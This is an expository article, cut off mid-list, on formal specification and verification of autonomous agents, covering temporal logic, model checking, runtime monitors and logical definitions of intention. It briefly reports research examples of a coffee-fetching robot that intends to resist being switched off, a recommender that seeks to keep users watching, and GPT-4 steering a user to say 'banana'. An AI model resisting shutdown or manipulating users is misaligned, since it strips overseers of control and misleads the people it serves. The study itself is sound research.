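# Formal specification and simulation-based verification of autonomous agent behaviour

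## Agents, specifications and the ways of checking them

Formal specification means writing down, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a system must and must not do. Formal verification uses mathematics to check that the system complies. Engineers first used both on ordinary programs and electronic circuits, and researchers now apply them to autonomous agents: robots, driverless cars, and programs in which a language model decides which other software to run. These systems choose their own actions, so nobody can work out their behaviour just by reading a list of instructions. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argued in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone cannot establish that an autonomous robot is correct or give a regulator enough evidence to certify it.

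A robot carries parcels around an office building where one corridor is closed for repairs. It must never enter the closed corridor, and it must eventually deliver its parcel. Checking these two rules requires different kinds of evidence, even though they look equally simple.

### Agents, states and traces

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of some goal. This shortens a classical definition by Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, which *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) quotes in full. In the full definition, an agent sits in an environment, receives sensory input from it, can change it, and acts without direct human intervention. The robot's environment is the floor plan, the doors and the people in the hall.

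A state is a snapshot of the facts that matter at one moment, which here are the robot's location and whether the parcel has arrived. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs, describes a system by its set of states, its initial state, and a transition relation that lists which states may follow which. A state may have several permitted successors, which allows for choice and chance. From the hall, for example, the robot might go to the office or into the corridor. Pnueli was mainly interested in computer programs but noted that the scheme also fits programs that drive robots, as long as change happens in discrete steps.

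A trace is the record of one run, as a sequence of states. Theorists usually make traces infinite. If a run stops, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, repeat its last state forever. A specification then divides all conceivable traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, and a system meets the specification when every trace it can produce satisfies it. Here are two traces of the robot:

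| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 and ever after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | depot, carrying parcel | hall, carrying parcel | office, parcel delivered | office, parcel delivered |
| Trace B | depot, carrying parcel | hall, carrying parcel | closed corridor, carrying parcel | office, parcel delivered |

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of traces. Its smallest parts are propositions that are true or false in a single state, such as *closed* (the robot is in the closed corridor), *hall* (it is in the hall) and *delivered* (the parcel has arrived). The signs ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then" combine them. Four operators then add time. With φ and ψ standing for any formulas, their meanings at a position in a trace are these:

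- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the following position.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position from now until just before that one.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later position. It abbreviates "true U φ".
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later position. It abbreviates ¬F¬φ: at no point does φ fail.

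A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The corridor rule becomes G ¬*closed*, and the delivery rule becomes F *delivered*.

G ¬*closed* is true on a trace if the robot is never in the corridor. It is true on trace A, where the robot is in the depot, then the hall, then the office forever, and false on trace B, where the robot is in the corridor at step 2. F *delivered* is true if *delivered* holds at one or more positions. Both traces satisfy it, since *delivered* holds at step 2 of trace A and step 3 of trace B. The X operator can express a rule about single moves. For example, G(*hall* → X ¬*closed*) requires that whenever the robot is in the hall, its next position is not the corridor. Trace A satisfies this formula because the robot goes from the hall to the office, and trace B violates it because the robot goes from the hall to the corridor.

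The U operator is easier to misread. The formula ¬*closed* U *delivered* requires the robot to stay out of the closed corridor until the parcel arrives, and requires the parcel to arrive. Trace A satisfies the formula and trace B does not. A robot that delivers the parcel and then drives home through the closed corridor also satisfies it, because the formula puts no condition on what happens after delivery.

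### Safety and liveness

G ¬*closed* is a safety property, which informally means that something bad never happens. In Alpern and Schneider's formal definition, every trace that violates a safety property has a finite opening part after which every possible continuation also violates the property. In trace B, this part ends at step 2. F *delivered* is a liveness property, which informally means that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite opening part of a trace has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. However long the robot has gone without delivering the parcel, it could still deliver it at the next step.

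Suppose an engineer simulates the robot for 10,000 steps. If the robot enters the corridor at step 4,000, the run refutes the corridor rule, and nothing later can change that. If the robot is still carrying the parcel at step 10,000, the run has not refuted the delivery rule, because the robot might deliver the parcel at step 10,001. The same is true of any longer simulation that ends before delivery.

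*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a version of LTL that captures this by giving a finite observation the verdict "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. For the corridor rule, a finite observation can give "false" but never "true", unless outside knowledge about the robot rules out some continuations. For the delivery rule, it can give "true", at the moment of delivery, but never "false". For some formulas, the verdict is always "undecided". If the robot takes orders all day, the natural requirement is that every request is eventually followed by a delivery, written G(*requested* → F *delivered*), where *delivered* now marks each moment of delivery. Any finite record can continue with all requests met, or with one request ignored forever. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no monitor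 will ever be useful for a property of this form.

The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "Deliver within 600 steps" is a safety property, because 600 steps without a delivery violate it, and no later delivery can undo the violation. Signal temporal logic, which engineers use when they search simulators for failures, has operators that include such time limits.

Specifications still need liveness properties because, as Hillel Wayne points out in his newsletter Computer Things, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, a robot that never leaves the depot obeys the corridor rule. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" was one of their examples. The formula ¬*closed* U *delivered* splits into the safety property "the robot does not enter the corridor before delivering" and the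 liveness property "the robot eventually delivers".

### Four ways of checking

In **deductive proof**, an engineer, usually with software help, derives a formula from a mathematical description of the system. Pnueli's method for safety properties is induction, which means showing that the property holds in the initial state and that every permitted step preserves it. The claim "the robot is not in the corridor" usually fails the second test, since a robot in the hall could step into the corridor next. The engineer has to strengthen the claim, for instance to "the robot is not in the corridor and its planned next position is not the corridor", and then show that the route planner preserves it. For the delivery rule, the engineer looks for a whole number that falls with every step, such as the remaining distance to the office. It cannot fall forever, so the robot must arrive. A finished proof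 covers every run of the described system, even one with infinitely many states. A failed attempt leaves the question open, because the property may be false or the engineer may have missed the right stronger claim. Software now does much of the work. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a proof that a ground rover avoids obstacles, in which software carried out 85% of the steps.

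**Model checking** checks every possible run of a finite model of the system, or in some tools the program itself, against a formula. Clarke, in *Model Checking*, dates the technique to the early 1980s, when he developed it with Emerson and Sistla, and Queille and Sifakis independently developed a similar one in Grenoble. For the corridor rule, the algorithm checks whether any sequence of permitted steps leads from the depot to the corridor. If one does, the tool prints it as a counterexample, which helps the engineer locate the fault. Model checking can also refute the delivery rule, which simulation could not. In a finite model, a run that never delivers must revisit some state, so the algorithm searches for a reachable loop, such as depot, hall, depot, hall, in which the parcel never arrives. The transition relation allows the robot to repeat such a loop forever. A positive result means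 that no run of the model violates the formula, but it does not show that the model is accurate. If the robot's wheels slip and the model leaves this out, the result does not cover it. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 robotics papers and counted 130 that used model checking, against 24 for runtime verification and 18 for theorem proving. Temporal logic was the most common language for the properties.

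**Simulation** needs an executable imitation of the agent and its environment, a set of starting situations, and a specification to evaluate on each trace. It can include the real control software, detailed physics and crowded halls that would be too complex for a model checker. A positive result means only that none of the runs tried violated the specification. Azaiez and colleagues repeat Dijkstra's 1969 remark that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". If the robot enters the corridor in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 independent random runs will show it doing so. Even crude simulation is good at finding faults, though. Luckcuck reports a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 bugs from a robot's field test, in which a low-fidelity simulator reproduced all but one.

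**Runtime monitoring** checks the actual agent while it works, or checks its logs afterwards. The monitor takes a formula and a stream of observed events. One common method rewrites the formula after each state into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. G ¬*closed* stays the same after a state in the hall, but becomes "false" after a state in the corridor. F *delivered* stays the same until the parcel arrives, then becomes "true". Amjad and colleagues proved that this procedure gives the correct verdicts on finite traces, provided the software can detect when a rewritten formula has become trivially true or false. A monitor needs no model of the building, so it also catches failures that the designers' model left out. But its verdict applies to only one run, and a monitor that only watches will report the corridor violation once the robot is already in the corridor. To prevent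 the violation, it must be able to block an action before the robot takes it.

Engineers can combine these methods. Luckcuck describes an autonomous vehicle whose designers used model checking to show that it keeps a safe distance from other vehicles under certain assumptions about traffic. On the road, a monitor checks whether the traffic still fits those assumptions. If it does not, the vehicle makes a safe stop.

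### Why exhaustive checking runs out

Simulation is useful even though model checking covers every run, because a system can have too many states to check in a reasonable time. If the office floor has 100 cells, the robot's battery has 10 charge levels, and the parcel is either aboard or delivered, there are 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 states. Adding 20 doors, each open or shut, multiplies this by 2²⁰, or about a million, giving 2.1 billion states. A second robot with its own position, battery and parcel multiplies the total by another 2,000, to 4.2 trillion. A checker that visits a million states per second would need 35 minutes for one robot, seven weeks for two and about 266 years for three.

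Researchers call this state explosion. Tripakis (2019) notes in *State explosion* that ten one-bit memory cells have 1,024 possible states, while the smallest cache of a single core in an ordinary Intel processor has roughly 2 to the power of 512,000. Clarke regards the explosion as inevitable in the worst case, but reports considerable progress on kinds of system that are common in practice.

Much of that progress comes from leaving details out of the model. If the battery is irrelevant to the corridor rule, the engineer can drop it, and can merge the 100 cells into four zones: depot, hall, corridor and office. This shrinks the one-robot model without doors from 2,000 states to 8. However, a coarse model may allow runs that the real robot could never perform, so the engineer has to check whether each counterexample is genuine. Leaving out something that does matter is worse, because the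 tool then reports success with no sign that anything is missing.

### Verification and validation

Every method so far is a form of verification, because it compares a system with a specification. Validation checks whether the specification, and the product built to it, is what people need. Luckcuck quotes Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?". NASA distinguishes the two by their evidence, which for verification shows that the product meets every "shall" statement in the requirements, and for validation shows that it works as its users expect where they will use it.

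Checking a system against a formula cannot reveal that the formula is wrong. Suppose the robot's developers specify ¬*closed* U *delivered*, which requires the robot to stay out of the closed area only until it delivers its parcel. A model checker can confirm that the robot satisfies this formula even if it returns through the closed area, where the cement is still wet. A conversation with the building manager might have exposed the mistake. F *delivered* is also too weak, because a delivery next year would satisfy it.

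### What engineers can see inside an agent

The choice of method also depends on how much of the agent's decision-making can be inspected. Luckcuck separates symbolic components, which work with explicit statements and rules, from sub-symbolic ones such as neural networks, which learn statistically from large amounts of data and are much harder to inspect.

BDI agents are the most open to inspection. A BDI agent is a program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which logicians express with the operators Bel, Goal and Int. In a BDI version of the delivery robot, an engineer could find the belief that the corridor is closed, the intention to go through the hall, and the rule that connects them. A model checker can explore what the program would decide under every combination of beliefs.

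Robots and self-driving vehicles usually combine several kinds of component. The route planner may consist of readable rules and the motor controller of differential equations, both of which suit formal analysis. The component that recognises a "corridor closed" sign in a camera image is likely to be a neural network, and engineers can inspect all of its weights without finding a rule about signs. A proof about the planner therefore typically assumes that the sensors report the world correctly.

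In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses the next action or tool call. Because that decision comes from a neural network, engineers can more readily examine the instructions, tool calls and results around it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and checks the resulting trace before, during or after execution. The model generates plans stochastically, so the same request can produce different plans, and checking one does not verify the others. The paper also interprets LTL on finite traces, which changes the verdict on liveness. If a simulation is cut off at 10,000 steps with the parcel still undelivered, F *delivered* is undecided, but a plan that has run to its last action without delivering the parcel has violated it.

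## How an agent's intentions are defined in logic

The operators Bel, Goal and Int let an engineer write rules about what an agent decides as well as where it goes. For the delivery robot, G ¬Int *closed* means that the robot never intends to be in the closed corridor. Checking this rule requires an exact definition of when Int *closed* is true. Competing definitions differ sharply on the common case of an agent that foresees a harmful result of its action and acts anyway.

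### Intention as commitment

Most logical definitions of an agent's intentions go back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account. *BDI Agent Architectures* (De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) summarises this account as two steps of practical reasoning. The agent first deliberates, weighing its conflicting desires and deciding what to bring about, and then uses means-ends reasoning to work out how. An intention is the commitment that the agent makes at the end of deliberation and then works out how to fulfil.

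Unlike an intention, a desire involves no commitment. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, give the example of someone who wants to marry Ann and also wants to marry Beth. A person can have both desires at once, and can even desire something they believe to be impossible. Intentions have to be consistent with each other and with what the person believes possible. They are also stable, in that a person keeps an intention until they believe that they have achieved it, that they cannot achieve it, or that it is now pointless because they have already reached the larger aim it served.

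Intention also differs from prediction. A patient who goes to the dentist for a filling may be as sure of the pain as of the filling, but only the filling plays the three roles that Bratman gave intentions. She has to find a means to it, such as booking an appointment. She rules out plans that conflict with it, such as a trip on the same day. If the first attempt to get the filling fails, she tries again, but she would not go back for the pain if the filling didn't hurt.

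### Cohen and Levesque: a goal the agent keeps

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) expressed this account in logic by defining intention in terms of belief, choice and time. Their logic uses possible worlds, each of which is one complete course of events. Bel p is true if p holds in every world that fits the agent's beliefs. The agent chooses the worlds it prefers from among these, and Goal p is true if p holds in every chosen world.

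Because the agent chooses only among worlds it believes possible, Bel p always implies Goal p. Someone who is certain that the sun will rise tomorrow therefore has the sunrise as a goal. Goal by itself is clearly much broader than intention, and the rest of the definition narrows it. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the steps, which use the abbreviation Later p for "p is false now but eventually true", or ¬p ∧ F p:

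- The agent has an **achievement goal** p if Goal(Later p) ∧ Bel ¬p. It believes p is false, and p comes true later in every world it has chosen.
- The agent has a **persistent goal** p if p is an achievement goal and the agent does not give up Goal(Later p) before it either believes p or believes G ¬p, meaning that p will never be true.
- The agent **intends** p if it has a persistent goal of a particular kind: to have itself done something that made p true, having believed just beforehand that it was about to bring p about, and having accepted that this particular course of action might be the one to do it.

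If the delivery robot has *delivered* as a persistent goal, it keeps that goal until it believes that the parcel has arrived or never can. If a passer-by takes the parcel to the office, the goal has come true, but the robot has not done what it intended because it did not make the delivery itself.

The last clause of the third step deals with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous about the plan that he swerves, and he hits and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The man believed he was about to kill his uncle, and then did something that killed him. But swerving into a pedestrian did not kill the uncle in any of the worlds the man had chosen, so he did not carry out his intention.

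Munindar Singh showed in 1992 that the definition prevents an agent from intentionally doing the same thing twice in a row. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes that he has just swung it, so "to have just swung the axe" cannot be an achievement goal, and his second swing cannot be intentional. Creel and colleagues repair this by attaching an expected outcome to each action, so that the lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each swing. Herzig and Lorini also point out that the definition does not require the action to cause the result. Someone who finishes breakfast just before sunrise could count as intending the sun to rise.

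### When a foreseen side effect becomes a goal

Let p stand for "the tooth is filled" and q for "the patient is in pain". Herzig and Lorini list two formulas that a logic of intention must not allow anyone to derive:

- Int p ∧ Bel(p → q) → Int q
- Int p ∧ G Bel(p → q) → Int q

Under the first formula, a patient who intends to have the filling and believes it will hurt also intends the pain. Under the second, she always holds that belief.

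In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the side effect does become a Goal. If the patient believes that fillings always hurt, then every world she considers possible in which she gets the filling also has the pain, and she has chosen only from those worlds. But an intention must be a persistent goal, and the pain need not be one. Suppose the dentist offers an anaesthetic. The patient stops believing that the filling must hurt, and she drops the pain as a goal even though she has not felt it and still thinks it possible. She can also drop it while still believing that fillings always hurt. If the dentist retires and she becomes convinced that she will never get the filling, she gives up both the filling and the pain, although she knows that she could still be in pain some other day.

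This blocks both formulas in general, but it gives the wrong result in the most ordinary case, where nothing unexpected happens. The patient starts out free of pain and knows it, always believes that fillings hurt, and gets her filling. Until then, all her chosen worlds contain a later filling and so a later pain. Once she believes that the tooth is filled, she also believes that she is in pain. She never drops the goal of being in pain before believing that she is in pain, so on this trace it satisfies every condition for a persistent goal. The same is true of the bystander's death when a bomber is certain that his bomb will kill a bystander as well as his target, and carries out the attack as planned.

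Creel and colleagues concede that the theory avoids treating side effects as intended "for the wrong reasons", and that their own revision still has a trace of the problem. The patient's lack of interest in the pain should be enough to establish that she does not intend it, but Cohen and Levesque's definition makes this depend on what she might later come to believe.

### Rao and Georgeff: intention as a separate attitude

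Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intention its own set of possible worlds rather than defining it in terms of belief and choice. Int p is true if p holds in all of these worlds. Each world is a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice or the outcome depends on chance.

A condition called strong realism links the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Every tree that fits the agent's beliefs must contain a goal tree, made by pruning the branches the agent does not want, and every goal tree must contain an intention tree made in the same way. The agent may also have goal and intention trees that match none of its belief trees. In all of the patient's belief trees, the filling hurts, but if one of her intention trees has a painless filling, Int(F *pain*) is false. This blocks both side-effect formulas, however permanent her beliefs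 are. It also removes the odd result about the sunrise, since believing something no longer makes it a goal.

This solution is weak because the logic permits the right answer but does not guarantee it. Whoever builds the model decides whether to include the tree with the painless filling. If they leave it out, the patient intends the pain in that model, and nothing in her preferences rules this out.

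Since intention is now a basic notion, the logic needs a separate rule for how long an agent keeps one. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* defines three commitment strategies:

- An agent with **blind** commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- An agent with **single-minded** commitment also drops the intention if it stops believing that it can achieve it.
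- An agent with **open-minded** commitment also drops the intention if it stops having it as a goal.

If the office burns down, a blindly committed delivery robot keeps looking for a way to deliver its parcel there, while a single-minded robot gives up once it learns of the fire. If the sender cancels the order, the single-minded robot still delivers because delivery is still possible. An open-minded robot turns back if the cancellation removes the delivery from its goals. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal is closest to single-minded commitment, although their agent must be convinced that success is impossible, not just doubt that it is possible, before it gives up.

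### Intentions that a computer can look up

A running BDI program contains a list of beliefs, usually a list of goals, and a library of plans, each marked with the situations it suits. It does not contain possible worlds. According to De Silva and colleagues, the program repeatedly takes in new events, updates its beliefs, selects plans in response, and carries out the next step of one of them. If a step is a subgoal, the program selects a plan for it and stacks that plan on top of the first. In these programs, an intention is the resulting stack of plans.

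Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use this structure to give the three operators a meaning that a computer can look up in the program's memory:

- Bel f is true if f follows from the program's beliefs, by whatever rules of inference its programming language uses.
- Goal f is true if f is among the program's goals.
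- Int f is true if f is among the program's goals and the program has selected a plan that can achieve it.

A model checker can then evaluate the operators in every state that the program can reach. One of Dennis and colleagues' examples is a robot that searches for people in collapsed buildings. With ∨ for "or", the requirement is:

Bel *found_human* → F(Bel *is_free* ∨ Int *make_free*)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes that the human is free or intends to free them. Written like this, the formula only constrains a robot that already has the belief at step 0, so an engineer who wants it to apply throughout the search puts G in front of the whole formula. Here is the start of a trace:

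| Step | Event | Bel *found_human* | Goal *make_free* | Int *make_free* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot searches | false | false | false |
| 1 | Its sensors detect a person under rubble | true | false | false |
| 2 | It adds a goal to free the person | true | true | false |
| 3 | It selects a plan for lifting the rubble | true | true | true |

At step 1 the robot acquires the belief, which obliges it to either carry out a rescue or form an intention to do so. Adopting the goal at step 2 does not meet this obligation, because the robot has no plan yet. The obligation ends at step 3.

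Suppose the rubble proves too heavy at step 4, and the robot drops the goal and drives away for good. If it still believes it has found a trapped human, it has a new obligation at step 4 that it never meets, so the trace violates the formula. But if the program deletes the belief *found_human* as the robot leaves, the trace satisfies the formula even though the person is still under the rubble. The trace also satisfies the formula if the robot wrongly believes the person is free. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit because their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world.

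Much of Bratman's notion is missing from this definition. A program can select a plan and abandon it one step later, and Int f was still true in between. Its goals may conflict with each other, because most of these languages require only that each goal be consistent in itself. An engineer who wants commitment has to demand it separately, for example with this formula:

G(Int *make_free* → (Int *make_free* U (Bel *is_free* ∨ Bel *cannot_free*)))

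This is roughly single-minded commitment, for a program that records *cannot_free* as a belief when it runs out of plans.

The side-effect formulas cannot be written in Dennis and colleagues' language, which allows only a simple fact after Bel, Goal or Int and so rules out Bel(p → q). An unwanted result is an intention only if it is on the list of goals. Unfortunately, the same is true of many of the means that an agent uses. Suppose the delivery robot's plan for reaching the office contains the plain action "drive through the closed corridor". On Bratman's account, the robot intends to go through the corridor, since that is how it means to deliver the parcel. In the program, *closed* is not a goal, so the robot satisfies G ¬Int *closed* even while it drives through the corridor. An engineer who wants to keep the robot out of the corridor should write the rule in terms of the robot's actions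 or its beliefs about where it is.

### Agents with no list of goals

Because a neural network has no list of goals to look up, researchers define its intentions by asking what it would do if an outcome were going to happen anyway. For example, a dental patient would cancel her appointment if her tooth were going to be filled without it, but not if only the pain were guaranteed, so she intends the filling and not the pain.

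Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, made this precise for an agent that maximises its expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. They start with a causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on others. The agent intends to affect a set of outcomes by doing an action if two conditions hold:

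1. If those outcomes were fixed at the values the action would give them, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent.
2. No smaller part of the set would be enough to make this true.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. The bomb will also kill Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. If we put the chance of jail at 10%, his expected utility from planting the bomb is 100 − 20 = 80. In a second version, Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. For the dental patient, we assign a utility of 10 to the filling and −3 to the pain.

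| Agent and outcomes | Acts | Does not act, but first outcome happens anyway | Does not act, but second outcome happens anyway | Does not act, but both happen anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (filling, pain) | 7 | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Louis wants Rufus dead (Rufus dies, Sibella dies) | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Louis wants both dead (Rufus dies, Sibella dies) | 80 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The patient would rather stay at home if her tooth were going to be filled anyway, since 10 is more than 7, so she intends to affect the filling. If only the pain were guaranteed, she would have no reason to stay at home, so she does not intend to affect it. Guaranteeing both would also keep her at home, but the filling alone is enough, so the second condition removes the pain from the set. Similarly, Louis intends Rufus's death and not Sibella's in the first version. In the second version, guaranteeing either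 death alone would not stop him from planting the bomb, but guaranteeing both would, so he intends both. It makes no difference how certain he is that Sibella will die. Cohen and Levesque's persistence condition could not reliably give this answer.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define which value of a variable the agent intends. It is the value with the highest expected utility among those the agent considers possible. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. A cure is the possible result with the highest expected utility, so the surgeon intends a cure even if the patient dies.

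Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome can depend on which variables the model uses. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent diverts it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is relative to a model. This matters beyond logic because the doctrine of double effect judges actions partly by whether the agent intended the harm.

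What an agent intends also depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down one that pays the same and would please his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is the other job, he intends only to impress her.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

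Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a flaw in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition selects the best outcome. Suppose a recommender system gets utility when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which is the best outcome for the system but one it cannot influence. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the "would happen anyway" test to outcomes in particular circumstances. They proved that, under their definition, an agent can intend to cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. The system then intends the user to watch when awake, but has no such intention when the user is asleep.

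The definition also covers means. If a robot has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends each of these steps when it succeeds, because it could skip that part of its plan if the step were going to happen anyway.

This definition still requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody can simply read out of a neural network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural one. An observer changes the environment so that an outcome will happen whatever the agent does. If the agent then behaves differently, it intended that outcome. They proved that the two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally under every such change and chooses its original behaviour over an alternative only when the original gives it strictly more utility.

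Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the right, so it had not been running there in order to get the coin. Another agent had trained with coins in many places, and it changed its route when the coin moved, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. A full test would also check every combination of outcomes that might explain the behaviour, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible in practice.

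Ward and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. In one test, a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call the emergency services. If the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

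These demonstrations use individual conversations, so they provide little evidence of how often the model would respond in the same way. A language model can also change its answer because of a small change in wording unrelated to the outcome being tested. Ward and colleagues treat a reply as different if its meaning has changed, and they admit that it is unclear how far a changed reply amounts to the change of policy their definition requires.

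Their last example shows how the behavioural definition can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user had the knowledge anyway. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Chisholm's driver did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A third prompt, which names C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it, would help test the literal reading. If the model refuses that as well, it was probably reacting to the word, and the earlier refusal is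 no evidence that it intended to teach the user anything.

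## Checking every decision an agent program can make

To check a formula that contains Bel, Goal or Int, a model checker has to generate every state the BDI program can reach and look up the agent's beliefs, goals or intentions in each one. Researchers have done this either by translating the program into the language of an existing checker or by running the program itself inside one.

### Translating the program for Spin

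In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues automatically translate programs in AgentSpeak, a BDI language, into Promela, the input language of the Spin model checker.

Spin needs a finite number of states, so the user first sets a maximum number of beliefs, waiting events, active plans and unread messages. If an agent exceeds one of these limits, the check stops with an error. In the translation, beliefs become entries in a list, and each plan becomes a procedure that runs one step at a time. With several agents, Spin tries every order in which they could update their beliefs, select plans and carry out steps, which covers agents that run at different speeds. The translator also replaces Bel, Goal and Int in the specification with tests on the lists, leaving an LTL formula that Spin can already check.

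Bordini and colleagues tried this on two cleaning robots in a grid of 25 squares. The first robot looks for garbage and carries it to the second, which burns it. The researchers expected that whenever the first robot believes there is garbage in its own square, there will eventually be garbage at the incinerator. This turned out to be false, though the mistake was in the specification and the robots had done their job. The first robot can drop the last piece at the incinerator, and the second can burn it before the first has updated its beliefs. The first robot then still believes there is garbage in its square, but no more will ever arrive at the incinerator.

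Bordini and colleagues also translated the same program into Java and checked it with Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java programs. For one property, Spin explored 333,413 states in 66 seconds, while JPF needed almost 19 hours for 236,946 states. JPF is slower because it works through compiled Java instructions, which contain far more detail than a Promela model.

### Running the actual program

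Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends JPF to check the agent program itself. This matters for certification because a regulator wants evidence about the software that will be deployed, and a separate model may differ from it.

*Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, explains how Agent JPF (AJPF) works. JPF runs Java programs in a special virtual machine that can save a state, follow one continuation, then return to follow another. Inside it, AJPF runs an interpreter for a BDI language, usually Gwendolen, and the interpreter runs the agent's program. After each step, AJPF numbers the new state and records whether each belief, goal, intention or action named in the specification holds there, gradually building a graph of all reachable states. The specification language omits the X ("next") operator, partly because it is unclear what should count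 as the next step of a BDI program.

The agent also needs something to perceive, so engineers list the perceptions its sensors could deliver and write a small artificial environment that picks combinations of them at random. In an ordinary run, the environment would pick one combination each time, but AJPF explores every possible choice as a separate branch.

To check the graph against a formula, the checker negates the formula and turns the result into an automaton, a machine that reads a trace state by state and accepts it only if it violates the original formula. The checker steps through the graph and the automaton together, and any run the automaton accepts is a counterexample.

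Suppose the delivery robot is in the hall and has two plans:

- If it does not believe there is a "closed" sign on the corridor, it turns towards the corridor and then drives in.
- If it does believe there is a sign, it turns towards the lift and then takes it.

The robot's camera looks for the sign before the robot chooses a plan and again after it has turned, and the robot updates its belief each time. The specification is G(*enter* → ¬Bel *sign*), which means that the robot never drives into the corridor while believing there is a sign. Its negation is F(*enter* ∧ Bel *sign*). The automaton for the negation starts in a location called "watching". It moves to "violated" if *enter* and Bel *sign* are ever true together, and then stays there. AJPF explores four runs:

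| First look | Plan chosen | Second look | Next action | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | lift | sign | takes the lift | watching |
| sign | lift | no sign | takes the lift | watching |
| no sign | corridor | no sign | drives into the corridor | watching |
| no sign | corridor | sign | drives into the corridor | violated |

The last run is a counterexample. The program tests for a sign only when it selects the plan, so it does not respond to a sign that comes into view during the turn. If the engineer adds a second test that runs just before the robot drives in, the automaton stays in "watching" on all four runs and the program satisfies the formula.

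One yes-or-no perception and two looks give four combinations. With ten such perceptions there would be about a million.

### Proving what the agent believes

The repaired robot never enters a corridor that it believes is closed, but it may still enter a closed corridor if its camera misses the sign. Dennis and colleagues, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, argue that the guarantee about belief is nevertheless the right one to seek from the agent. Their argument has four premises:

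1. Nobody can model the physical world completely. A proof of G ¬*bad* for a whole system therefore depends on assumptions about the world, which are often buried in the code of the model, where even the modellers may overlook them.
2. The world influences the agent's decisions only through its perceptions, and engineers can list these. A satellite's control system may measure a fuel pressure of 65.3, but the agent learns only whether the thruster is broken.
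3. If the agent decides correctly under every combination of perceptions, it decides correctly however the world behaves.
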